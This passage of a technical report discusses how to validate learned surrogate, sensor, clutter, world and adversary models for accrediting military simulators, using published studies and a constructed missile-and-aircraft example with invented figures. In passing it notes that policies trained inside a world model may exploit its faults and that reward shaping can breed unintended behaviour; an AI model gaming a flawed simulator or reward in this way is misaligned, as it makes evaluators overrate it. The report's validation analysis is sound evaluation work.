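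| Engineered rotor model alone | 0.982 | 0.074 | 0.369 |
| Network alone, slow training data | 1.194 | 0.006 | 0.605 |
| Hybrid, slow training data | 0.549 | 0.021 | 0.290 |

The hybrid had less than half the pure network's force error and followed the real path more closely than either of its parts. However, its torque error was more than three times the pure network's. The engineered torque model had a larger error than a dummy model that always predicted zero (0.029), and the correction did not fully fix it. Keeping the engineered part therefore helps only where that part is reasonably good. On the slowest flights, which resembled the training data, the pure network did about as well as the hybrid.

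*Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) reports a similar gain in simulation, where a learned correction reduced a drone model's acceleration error on test flights from 0.603 to 0.173. The researchers simulated the drag missing from the model with a formula they had chosen themselves, so this was an easier test than flight in real air.

The NeuroBEM network had no preset limit on its correction. Other designs impose one. Deep Dynamics, which *Verifying Physics-Informed Neural Network Fidelity using Classical Fisher Information* (2026) describes, estimates coefficients for the tyres and drivetrain of an autonomous racing car, and ordinary equations of motion do the rest. *Fine-Tuning Hybrid Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Vehicle Dynamics Model Estimation* (2024) gives the formula that keeps each coefficient Φ between a lower and an upper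 limit:

Φ = Φ_low + σ(*z*)(Φ_high − Φ_low)

Here σ maps the network's raw output *z* into the range from 0 to 1. Reviewers can judge the coefficient's limits without understanding the network, since a tyre specialist knows what values are plausible. But σ is nearly flat at both ends, so a coefficient that drifts towards a limit during training may get stuck there.

Developers who are keeping an engineered model anyway should check whether it is fast enough without a network. Developers often justify learned models by their speed, but *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found that the published comparisons are often unfair. Of 76 articles claiming that machine learning beat a standard solver on a fluid equation, 60 had used a weak baseline. Some compared a rough learned answer with a highly accurate conventional one, although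 the conventional solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient solver. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the conventional method performed better in seven. They left physics-informed networks out of the review because standard methods were already known to beat them at solving equations forward from given conditions.

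The review covers only fluid equations, and some learned models did outperform conventional ones. Even so, a programme office should ask how fast the parent model runs when it only has to match the surrogate's accuracy. If a coarser version of the parent takes seconds instead of three minutes, the authority may be able to accredit that conventional model instead and avoid most of these problems.

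### Whether known physics makes a model accreditable

Developers may argue that a model with established physics built in should be accredited for conditions beyond its test data. This has some merit, because the Department of Defense manual lets physical law support such an extension and the drone hybrid extrapolated better than the pure network. But the argument holds only if the developers enforced the right equation with the right values in it.

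McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, deliberately trained networks on equations with a wrong coefficient. One test problem was the flow in a box whose lid slides sideways, at a Reynolds number of 400. With coefficients wrong by 5% to 100%, the solutions differed from the correctly specified ones by 26% to 71%, yet the training loss stayed within the normal variation between runs. The correctly specified networks also had sizeable errors on this flow, so the wrong coefficient may not account for the whole difference. The loss did not reveal the wrong coefficient because it measures agreement with whatever equation the developers supplied.

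McShannon and Dietrich also show how to recover the coefficient from a finished network. For the coasting missile, the value of *k* that best fits the network's own output is

*k̂* = −Σ *v̂*²(d*v̂*/d*t*) / Σ *v̂*⁴,

summed over many moments. Validators compare *k̂* with the documented value, without retraining or live data. On Burgers' equation, a standard test problem in fluid dynamics, the method wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks. After the shorter of two training schedules, it caught every error of 2% or more and 9 of 12 errors of 1%. Those thresholds apply to that equation only. In another problem the coefficient also shaped the network's architecture, and when both contained the same wrong value, errors of up to 2% went undetected.

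This audit would catch a mistyped coefficient or a mix-up of units, but not a documented value that is itself wrong. That error is more likely with an enemy missile whose drag coefficient comes from an intelligence estimate. Even if the law of drag is well established, only comparison with live shots can test the coefficient.

Even when a model uses the right equation, effects the equation omits may determine the outcome. In *Amortized Inference for Model Rocket Aerodynamics*, Pandey and Pandey (2025) trained a network on 10,000 simulated flights to estimate corrections to a model rocket's drag and thrust. Even with these corrections, the predictions for eight real flights were too high on the whole, with an average error in peak height of 12.3 metres. The researchers attribute the overprediction to the gap between idealised physics and real flight. The inputs included a measured peak height,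 so the result is weak evidence about forecasting from launch conditions alone.

### A 5% limit in the constructed example

Suppose the developers of the constructed missile model replace the pure network with a hybrid. They keep the engineered drag *D*₀ and let a network adjust it:

*D* = *D*₀(1 + *c*), with *c* clipped to between −0.05 and 0.05.

The simulated drag is therefore always within 5% of what the engineered equation gives for the same speed and altitude. No input can make the network double the drag or turn it into thrust, as an unrestricted network might.

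The effect on range is also limited, at least in a simplified case. The missile starts coasting in level flight at 1,000 metres per second and needs at least 400 to catch its target. With constant air density, its speed after a distance *x* is 1,000*e*^(−*kx*), and the engineered model gives it a range of 40 kilometres. Raising the drag by 5% shortens the range to 38.1 kilometres, and lowering it by 5% extends the range to 42.1.

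| Distance to target (km) | Arrival speed with 5% more drag (m/s) | With engineered drag (m/s) | With 5% less drag (m/s) | Can the network change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 421 | 438 | 457 | No, always a hit |
| 39 | 391 | 409 | 428 | Yes |
| 41 | 373 | 391 | 410 | Yes |
| 44 | 347 | 365 | 384 | No, always a miss |

The arrival speed never changes by more than about 5%, but between 38.1 and 42.1 kilometres that is enough to turn a hit into a miss. An aircraft that tries to stay just out of reach may spend much of its time near these distances. If survival depended on a shot from within this band in 150 of the 1,000 simulated missions, the network could determine the outcome of all 150, well over the 101 false successes that would put the aircraft below its requirement.

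The clip also limits only the learned part's influence, not the engineered model's errors. Suppose the real motor burns longer than the intelligence estimate, and the missile starts coasting at 1,100 metres per second. The real missile then reaches 44.2 kilometres, but the hybrid's prediction is 2.1 kilometres short even with the correction at its limit.

A smaller error could be harder to notice. If the real speed at burnout were 1,047 metres per second, the missile would reach 42 kilometres, and a network fitted to range data could match that by cutting the drag by just under 5% to compensate for the simulator's lower burnout speed. The range would then be correct, but after 10 kilometres of coasting the simulated missile would be flying at 804 metres per second instead of 833, giving the simulated aircraft slightly longer to react.

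Validators can measure how much the correction matters by repeating the 1,000 missions with *c* held at −0.05 and again at 0.05. They should also try intermediate values, because a faster missile may overshoot a turning target at close range, so the worst case need not lie at either limit. If the aircraft still succeeds in 840 missions at the worst setting, the network's exact output probably does not affect the purchase decision. If the count falls to 780, the authority needs evidence about the correction from live shots near the edge of the missile's range. The developers should also log how often *c* reaches its limit in ordinary runs. A correction that is nearly always at −0.05 suggests that the engineered model is wrong by more than the clip allows the network to correct.

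## Validating learned sensor, clutter and scene models

A 5% limit on a learned correction works for a missile's drag because drag is a single number and engineers know roughly what it should be. An infrared image contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and nobody can state a plausible range for each one. Validators of a learned sensor model therefore have to compare whole images or signals with real ones, and which comparisons they can make depends on how the model produces its output.

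### Clutter generators, reconstructions and world models

A common design for a clutter generator is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which *A Sea-Land Clutter Classification Framework for Over-the-Horizon-Radar* (2023) describes in a radar setting. A generator *G* turns random noise *z* into an artificial echo pattern. A discriminator *D* receives a pattern and estimates the probability that it is real. In its standard form, training alternates between the two networks on

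min_G max_D E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))],

where *x* is a recorded pattern. The discriminator's training raises this quantity by separating real from artificial more reliably, and the generator's training lowers it by producing patterns that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. The referent is the whole collection of recordings. Validators can compare 10,000 generated sweeps with 10,000 recorded ones, but no single generated sweep has a real counterpart.

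A reconstruction starts from recordings of one particular place. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network receives a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour *c* and a density σ. To compute a pixel, software follows a ray from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it:

*C* = Σᵢ *T*ᵢ(1 − *e*^(−σᵢδᵢ))*c*ᵢ

Here δᵢ is the spacing between points and *T*ᵢ is the fraction of light that gets past everything in front of point *i*. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the photographs. Instead of training a network, Gaussian splatting fits a very large number of translucent blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. With either method, validators can hold back some of the photographs and compare them with the computed images pixel by pixel, but only for viewpoints close to the camera's path.

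A world model predicts the next image from the previous ones and the agent's action, and the agent uses that prediction to choose its next action. If validators feed in the actions from a recording, they can compare the generated video with what actually happened. Once the agent does something that nobody did in the recording, they have no real outcome to compare the video with.

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) explain why the agent's own choices are a particular problem. A driving world model learns from recordings of human drivers, so its predictions are reliable only for the combinations of scene and action that those drivers produced. They call the missing combinations the action-coverage gap. If a model learned from recordings of pilots who avoided steep dives, an uncrewed aircraft that prefers such dives would spend much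 of its time in that gap.

### Statistics of the signal

The easiest test for a clutter generator is whether its echoes have the right strengths and the right correlation with one another. *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter* (2022) simulates clutter with a widely used formula,

*c* = √*s* · *z*,

in which *z* is Gaussian noise with a chosen correlation between pulses and *s* is a random multiplier with an average of 1. A shape parameter ν controls how much *s* varies. When ν is large, the clutter is smooth, and when ν is small, it contains occasional strong spikes that look like targets.

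A generator that smooths away the spikes makes the aircraft's radar look much better than it is. A simple radar reports a detection wherever the echo's power exceeds a threshold. In smooth clutter, the probability of exceeding *T* times the average power is *e*^(−*T*), so a threshold of 9.2 gives one false alarm in 10,000 resolution cells. In clutter with ν = 1 and the same average power, the same threshold gives about 76 false alarms. To get back to one, engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 28 times the average, and the radar would miss weaker targets.

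The correlation between clutter echoes can matter as much as the distribution of their strengths. *Sampling Spatially Correlated Clutter* (2008) notes that correlation effects often dominate a system's performance. For example, a radar may average 16 successive sweeps to suppress clutter. Averaging reduces the fluctuation to 25% of its original size if the echoes are independent from sweep to sweep, but only to 73% if every pair of sweeps has a correlation of 0.5. A generator that matches the distribution of strengths exactly but omits this correlation could therefore make the radar suppress clutter better than it would at sea.

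GANs can reproduce both the distribution of grey levels and their autocorrelation, at least on images whose statistics are known in advance. *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks* (2022) trained GANs on simulated medical images, some of which contained speckle, a grain that also appears in radar images. For fully developed speckle, the networks reproduced the expected Rayleigh distribution and the autocorrelation.

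Real clutter changes with wind, sea state and viewing angle, so validators need to make these comparisons separately for each set of conditions. Pooled statistics can match even if the generator produces rough seas when the simulator is set to calm ones. The tests also cannot cover structure that validators did not think to measure, such as a line of wave crests moving steadily through the picture.

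### Visual realism scores

Developers of image and video models usually report scores for visual realism. Some compare a generated image directly with its real counterpart. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on squared pixel errors, while LPIPS compares the two images after a trained network has converted each into a set of features, such as textures and shapes. When there is no counterpart, developers compare two collections of images instead. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) converts every image into features, summarises each collection by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

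*d*² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same distance to video clips. Lower values are better for both.

That formula doesn't include the agent's action. A driving model that always turned the opposite way from the driver's steering could still get a perfect FVD if the recordings contained equal numbers of similar left and right turns.

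Scores that compare generated output with a real counterpart can also be poor guides to whether the two look the same to people. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) generated robot videos from recorded actions and asked people whether each looked the same as the real video. Mean squared pixel error, LPIPS and a third common score each had a correlation of only about 0.4 with those judgments.

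### Whether a perception system behaves the same

A more relevant test is to give the aircraft's own software real and generated versions of the same scene and compare the outputs. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to four perception models for cars, three that locate vehicles and other objects and one that maps the road layout.

Lindström and colleagues used NeuRAD, the leading method for reconstructing driving scenes at the time, to render views of scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The views lay between images that NeuRAD had trained on, and each had a real photograph to compare with. The score below, mean average precision, is higher when a model finds more of the real objects and makes fewer false detections. To measure agreement, they scored the detections on rendered images as if those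 on real images were correct, did the same in reverse, and averaged the two scores, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Perception model | Score on real images | Score on rendered images | Relative drop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (objects) | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR (objects) | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer (objects) | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 (road layout, unfamiliar places) | 26.6 | 23.2 | 13% | 67.1 |

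PETR and BEVFormer performed almost equally well on real images, but PETR's performance dropped twice as much on rendered ones. A validator therefore cannot certify a rendered scene as realistic in general, only for a named version of the perception software, and each new version needs a new comparison. Agreement between the real and rendered cases also fell with distance, which is a bad sign for a seeker that has to find its target when the target is only a few pixels wide.

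Lindström and colleagues tested under favourable conditions, excluding night scenes and heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare and spray. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) likewise reports that NeRFs do well on static scenes in controlled light but have difficulty with changing weather and light and with passing objects.

The proposed remedy was to retrain the perception models to tolerate rendering faults. Training PETR on images altered to resemble NeRF output reduced the drop in its score from 48% to 32%, but its score on real photographs also fell, from 38.6 to 31.4. BEVFormer's results improved with little downside when its training included rendered images. Even when retraining works, it is awkward for an accreditor because it changes the system under test to suit the simulator. Unless the air force fields the retrained version, the simulated results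 will apply to a different system from the one on the aircraft.

A simulator also has to show views that the camera never recorded. When Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual car sideways, agreement for a retrained BEVFormer fell from 77 with no shift to 68 at one metre and 60 at two. When they turned the cameras by 90 degrees, the score for MapTRv2 fell from 24.6 to 5.2. Adding rotated renderings to MapTRv2's training data raised its score at 90 degrees to 17.3. Much of the drop therefore probably came from the unfamiliar view rather than poor rendering, but nobody could measure how much because no real photographs existed from those viewpoints.

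The study offers some support for realism scores. LPIPS and FID tracked agreement better than the other scores, and FID needs no matching photograph. Once validators have established how FID relates to agreement for their own sensor and software, they could use it to estimate how far a virtual camera can move from a recorded path before agreement becomes too low. However, an aircraft may depart from that path by kilometres.

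### The admissibility ladder

World models need additional tests because they also generate what happens next. Conventional testing evaluates an untrusted policy in a trusted simulator, but a world model used as the simulator is itself a learned system that nobody has validated. Oefinger and colleagues propose five successive levels that a generative world model must reach before its results count as evidence. They adapt two principles from established practice, that a simulator needs enough fidelity for its declared use and that its developers must state the conditions in which their claims hold.

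| Level | What a developer may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | Only that the world looks plausible | Visual and temporal realism scores |
| L1, action-robust | The world responds to the policy, and different actions lead to different results | Generated videos that vary systematically with the commanded action |
| L2, envelope-declared | Results are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time | A declared training envelope, a limit on drift, and software that detects and refuses inputs outside the envelope |
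| L3, failure-attributable | Analysts can detect failures at or beyond the boundary and trace them to the simulator or the policy | Known signs of failure outside the envelope, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the envelope, success in simulation predicts success in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

The important step is from L1 to L2. At L1, a simulated car has to turn when the policy steers, but it may turn at an impossible rate. At L2, its reactions must also match real behaviour, such as measured vehicle dynamics, inside the declared envelope. As with a neural surrogate, the training data determine that envelope, so developers have to estimate where it ends. They can train several models and treat strong disagreement between them as a sign that an input lies outside it. Results from outside the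 envelope are inadmissible at every level, including L4.

Oefinger and colleagues present the ladder as an initial proposal, and it is still unclear whether its levels are sufficient or in the right order. They also call the gap between a generative world model and reality "immeasurable", which seems too strong, since L4 requires developers to measure part of the gap. Validators can check whether policies that succeed in the model also succeed in the world, even though they cannot check an individual future that the model generates.

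### Two driving models on the lower levels

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), two openly available world models that generate driving video from a commanded path. They used 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or starting from rest. For each clip, they gave the model a path, generated the video and used a learned estimator to recover the car's movement from it. The estimator's errors limit the precision of the results.

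| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Time for which the average error stayed within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista scored better than Epona on FVD, the usual measure of video realism, and its lead was larger on a version of FVD that is more sensitive to motion (51.6 against 86.1, where lower is better). Epona followed commands better on every measure. Anyone choosing a test simulator by FVD would have picked Vista, which did the wrong manoeuvre two times out of three. Two models are too few to establish how often realism and responsiveness diverge, but the comparison shows that a good realism score does not remove the need to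 test how a model responds to commands.

Both models passed L1 because it required them only to follow the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance (one time in eight). That is a very lenient standard for a test simulator. Epona still produced the wrong manoeuvre in 46% of its videos, and both models were poor at starting and stopping.

Neither model reached L2. The tolerance of 1.8 metres is half the width of a US traffic lane, and the times of 1.6 and 3.2 seconds are how long each simulated car stayed that close to the commanded path. Oefinger and colleagues did not compare the cars' reactions with measured physical dynamics or test whether either system could detect and reject inputs outside its training envelope. They did not attempt L3 or L4. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because they scored existing Vista videos but generated Epona's with their own adapter.

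### How well simulated verdicts have matched reality

The evidence for L4 comes mainly from robot arms. Quevedo and colleagues ran a robot policy named OpenVLA inside their world model, had a vision-language model judge whether it succeeded, and compared the results with those from LIBERO, a conventional simulator. Although OpenVLA had supplied some of the training data, the world model underestimated its success rate, giving 0.69 against 0.91 in LIBERO on the easiest group of tasks and 0.16 against 0.47 on the hardest. They then added noise to the policy's actions until it almost always failed. At the lowest noise level, the world model gave a success rate of 0.50, when the correct figure was 0.09. It still ranked the policies correctly, but similar errors could seriously mislead an air force deciding whether to buy an unfamiliar aircraft, by understating the performance of the aircraft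 it knows and overstating that of the new one.

In the final version of that work, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, in *WorldGym*, report that success rates in the world model correlate highly with those of real robots. A third-party summary of *WorldGym* gives the correlation as 0.78. Newer systems report higher figures:

- *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs for each policy.
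- *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task. Two other world models scored 0.33 and 0.67 on the same combinations.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, but it replayed the actions that they had taken in the real world, so they never had to react to a generated image. With only six policies, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to almost 1.
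- *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports 0.989 for eight policies, compared with a leaderboard of real-world results.

A world model's predicted success rates can correlate highly with the real rates and still be wrong. If a model always predicted half the real rate plus 50 percentage points, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but an aircraft with a real success rate of 60% would appear to meet an 80% requirement. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, defends the method on the grounds that predicted rates can help to rank policies even when they do not match reality. A ranking helps a developer choose the best of five versions, but an air force checking one aircraft against a fixed requirement needs an accurate rate.

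The line fitted to *ProWorld*'s results is more informative than their correlation because it shows how the error changes with the real success rate. At a real rate of 80%, the line gives a simulated rate of 76%, and at a real rate of 20%, it gives 27%. Before the developers added recordings of failures to the training data, it gave 34% at a real rate of 20%. Other studies also found that learned models overestimate weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its baseline models showed completed tasks after the robot had failed to grasp the object. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, although there were only five real runs for each task and policy.

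*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) put seven world models through a harder test and got much worse results. On 20 tasks for a two-armed robot, the models' correlations with a conventional simulator ranged from −0.31 to 0.60, while repeated runs of that simulator had a correlation of 0.94. The models' correlations were probably low partly because Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task. Studies that pool several tasks can get a higher correlation because some tasks are harder than others for both real and simulated robots.

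The world model that best predicted the policies' success rates had a correlation of only 0.05 with the reference on the stage of the task at which different policies failed. In 60 pairs of similar scenes, the reference success rate was much lower in one scene than in the other, and the seven world models underestimated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's reference success rate from 100% to 0%. Only two of the models predicted any decline, and both put it at 20 percentage points.

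That result concerns agreement with another simulator, so it does not directly measure error against reality. It is still highly relevant to operational testing, where testers often look for the conditions in which performance collapses. A simulator that smooths out the collapse could produce a reasonable average while missing the result testers most need.

Good agreement on familiar policies may not carry over to new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a fault in the model. The risk is greater if developers also train the policy inside the world model, because training rewards any behaviour that succeeds there. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends judging these models partly by whether they avoid errors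 that a policy can exploit.

### From cars and robots to military sensors

The order of the tests transfers well to military simulators. Validators of an infrared scene should check the signal first, then the response of the aircraft's own software, and then, if the model also predicts events, the model's response to the aircraft's actions. The numerical results do not transfer, because a 24% drop for a car's object detector in daylight cannot be used to estimate the drop for an infrared seeker looking at a distant aircraft.

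Radar and infrared also pose problems that ordinary cameras do not. A radar illuminates the scene itself, so the echo depends on the radar's frequency, waveform and viewing angle. Clutter recorded with one radar may be wrong for another over the same sea. In the infrared, surfaces emit radiation according to their temperature, so a scene reconstructed from a noon recording has noon temperatures built into it. Image models commonly produce 256 brightness levels per colour, whereas many infrared cameras record 16,384, and the seeker's software may depend on differences that are lost when values are rounded to 256 levels. FID and LPIPS use networks trained on everyday pictures, so a good score on infrared images means little until validators have shown that it predicts the seeker's behaviour.

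Enemies also choose conditions deliberately, and will use decoys and jamming that the aircraft's sensors have not encountered before, whereas most drivers behave much like those in the recordings. This makes L2's requirement to detect and refuse unfamiliar inputs more important for a military simulator than for a driving one.

Military developers can avoid much of the difficulty with world models by using a learned model only to produce sensor images. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, a driving system that does this and leaves traffic and physics to a conventional simulator. In an air combat simulator built this way, ordinary code would track every aircraft, missile and decoy, and the learned model would only turn their positions into an infrared image. Validators would know where everything should be. If the simulator releases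 a decoy at 12 seconds, they can check that it appears in the right place, at the right size and brightness, and that it is still there a second later. An error in the image would also be easier to distinguish from an error by the aircraft. For accreditation, this arrangement seems clearly better than a world model that generates the whole engagement.

### Four hundred approaches in the constructed example

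The constructed simulator already works like this, since its infrared generator supplies only images. Its validators have recordings of 400 approaches to a target, all from flights the developers did not use for training. For each approach, they give the generator the recorded positions, weather and time of day, then run the aircraft's target recognition software on both the real and the generated images. The figures are invented.

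| Constructed recordings | Approaches | Target found in real images | Target found in generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys or cloud in view | 100 | 50 (50%) | 80 (80%) |
| Clear view | 300 | 270 (90%) | 244 (81%) |
| All | 400 | 320 (80%) | 324 (81%) |

The totals differ by only one percentage point because two large errors happen to cancel. The generated decoys and clouds are too easy to tell from a target, and the clear scenes are slightly too hard. Comparing the results case by case shows that something is wrong even without the breakdown, because the software gave the same answer on both versions in only 316 of the 400 approaches (79%).

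The errors cancel only when decoys and cloud appear in a quarter of the approaches. Suppose the stated enemy force uses decoys in half of all missions. The software would then find the target in 70% of real missions and 81% of simulated ones. Over 1,000 missions, the aircraft would find about 107 targets only in the simulator. If finding the target were enough for success in those missions, there would be about 107 false successes, more than the 101 that would put the aircraft below its requirement.

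The developers could retrain the generator with more recordings of decoys, though the validators would then need fresh approaches to test it. The authority could also restrict the present generator to clear views, where its error understates the aircraft's performance. An 80% result under that restriction would be fairly safe evidence about missions in clear air, but the air force would still have no estimate for missions against an enemy who uses decoys.

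## Checking whether learned adversaries behave like the real enemy

Validators could compare each image from the infrared generator with a real one, but they have no such reference for the constructed simulator's learned enemy pilots, because nobody has recorded the real enemy fighting this aircraft. A high win rate is poor evidence that the learned pilots are realistic, although win rate is much easier to measure than realism.

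Reinforcement learning finds whatever behaviour earns reward under the simulator's rules. A real enemy pilot has orders, follows doctrine and habits from training, knows only what the sensors and radio report, and is afraid of dying. A learned pilot has none of these limits unless developers build them into the simulator or the reward. An agent that always knows where its target is will make the aircraft being tested look worse than it is, while one that flies into every missile will make it look better. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) separates applications such as pilot training, where models reflect human behaviour, from uncrewed combat aircraft, which do not need to fight like people.

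### What the AlphaDogfight agents could see

In August 2020, DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials ended with a simulated duel in which an AI agent from the contractor Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the university defence research laboratory that organised the trials. The trials were meant to test whether AI could learn close-range air combat. Although the agents were not intended as models of any enemy, they are a useful example of what training to win can produce.

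Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules from the point of view of the team that came second. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise, and agents could adjust their controls 50 times per simulated second. They did not fire a gun. An aircraft lost health whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its opponent, inside a cone two degrees wide. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

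*D* = (3000 − *d*)/2500.

At 3,000 feet the cone is only about 105 feet across, which favours an agent with perfect data and very fast corrections. The damage formula also omits the direction of attack. Two aircraft flying head-on at 400 knots each would cross the damage zone in under two seconds. An agent that kept its nose on the target throughout would do 0.93 units of damage, as much as 0.93 seconds of steady aim from 500 feet behind. Human pilots have good reason to avoid such passes because a small misjudgement can cause a collision, but the formula does not include that risk.

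DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset designed to provide the same information the agent received, including range, closing speed and the health of both aircraft. This made the contest fairer but less like flying in a real cockpit.

The organisers also built practice opponents. They describe the best of these, AlphaMav0, as simulating an expert pilot, although it trained entirely by self-play, without human input. In self-play, an agent fights earlier copies of itself, and once it wins often enough, a copy of it joins the pool of opponents. This can produce expert skill, but nothing in it would make the agent fight like a particular air force. DeMay and colleagues warn that small rewards for intermediate steps often encourage unintended behaviour. They suggest starting with easier tasks instead, which may avoid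 that problem but does not teach the agent doctrine.

### Instructors rate the recordings

A common way to judge behaviour is to show recordings to experts, preferably without telling them which ones come from the learned model. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020) did this with simulated enemy fighters for training Dutch F-16 pilots. Professionals had already written four behaviour models, each controlling a team of four aircraft. Toubman generated four more with dynamic scripting, which selects rules from a library and gives more weight to those that lead to wins. The library contained the professionals' rules and slight variants of them, such as a turn to the left instead of the right.

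In an early version of the method, an aircraft attacking one opponent while under attack from another sometimes kept switching between attack and defence. Toubman thought this might work quite well in automated simulations but found it unacceptable in training because no human would fly that way. He changed the method to produce finite-state machines, in which an aircraft is in only one state, such as attacking or defending, at any moment.

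Pilots then fought all eight teams without knowing who or what had written them. Five weapons instructors watched recordings and rated how often the simulated enemy did each of eight things, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They also rated their agreement with a ninth statement, that the enemy had tested the pilots' skills.

| What the simulated enemy did | Professionals' models | Generated models | Result |
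|---|---|---|---|
| Forced the pilots to change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | Equivalent |
| Forced them to change how they used missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | Equivalent |
| Came close enough to affect their tactics | 3.18 | 3.92 | Different |
| Kept them from firing unthreatened | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |
| Reacted to their positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | Equivalent |
| Reacted to the reach of their missiles | 2.75 | 3.33 | Different |
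| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
| Tested their combat skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |

Failing to find a difference in the undecided row does not prove similarity, as with the four long missile shots in the constructed example. An ordinary significance test assumes that the two averages are equal. Here the evidence was too weak to reject that assumption (*p* = 0.077), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.95 points.

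An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the averages differ by at least some margin δ, and analysts must find enough evidence to reject it. Toubman used two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of δ or more in each direction. The models pass only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. For the undecided row, the interval ran from 0.03 to 0.87 and δ was 0.80, so the models failed this test too.

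The result depends heavily on the margin. With no agreed standard available, Toubman used a published formula,

δ = 4.58*s*/√*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *n* is roughly the number of ratings in each group. The margins ranged from 0.59 to 1.00 points. The formula makes the margin wider when assessors disagree more or provide fewer ratings, and a quarter of the ratings would double it. An accreditation authority should instead set the margin in advance, based on how large a difference would affect the decision. The ratings were also less independent than the test assumes, because five people supplied all 52 or fewer ratings for each item.

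Even a perfect result would have shown only that the generated models were as good as the professionals' models, which the instructors rated as behaving intelligently slightly less often than "sometimes". Toubman concluded that the generated models were moderately valid for training. In a later interview with Roos (2021), he called them at least as good as the handwritten ones, a stronger claim than the ratings support. He also saw the two significant differences as a good sign because the generated enemies were more challenging. That makes sense for training, but in a test simulator an enemy that is too challenging is also an error. One instructor said that some of the generated manoeuvres were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they offered no direct tactical advantage.

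### Comparison with doctrine and recorded exercises

Validators can check some behaviour without asking for an overall impression. If doctrine tells enemy pilots to break off when fuel is low, they can count how often the learned pilots do so. Perfect obedience would also be suspicious, since real pilots sometimes break the rules. Validators can estimate how often this happens from recorded exercises.

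In the constructed example, friendly pilots have flown 50 exercises using the enemy's estimated doctrine. Validators start the learned pilots from the same positions and note whether they turn away after the aircraft's first shot. The human pilots turned away in 30 exercises (60%) and the learned pilots in 23 simulations (46%). Treating the two sets as independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 30 percentage points. The authority had set a margin of 10 points, so the learned pilots have not passed. A developer could still truthfully report no significant difference, because the 95% interval runs from −5 to 33 points and includes zero. Even if both true rates were 50%, validators would need about 430 exercises and as many simulations for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence.

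They can find out more easily whether the difference matters. In the 1,000 constructed missions, the aircraft succeeded in 530 of the 540 where the enemy pressed on and in 370 of the 460 where the enemy turned away. If the success rate in each group stayed the same and the enemy turned away 60% of the time, overall success would fall from 90% to 88%. At 79%, the top of the 95% interval, overall success would be 84%, so this error alone would not put the aircraft below its 80% requirement.

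Developers can also use the recordings to train the agent. In imitation learning, they adjust the policy π to maximise

Σᵢ log π(*a*ᵢ|*s*ᵢ),

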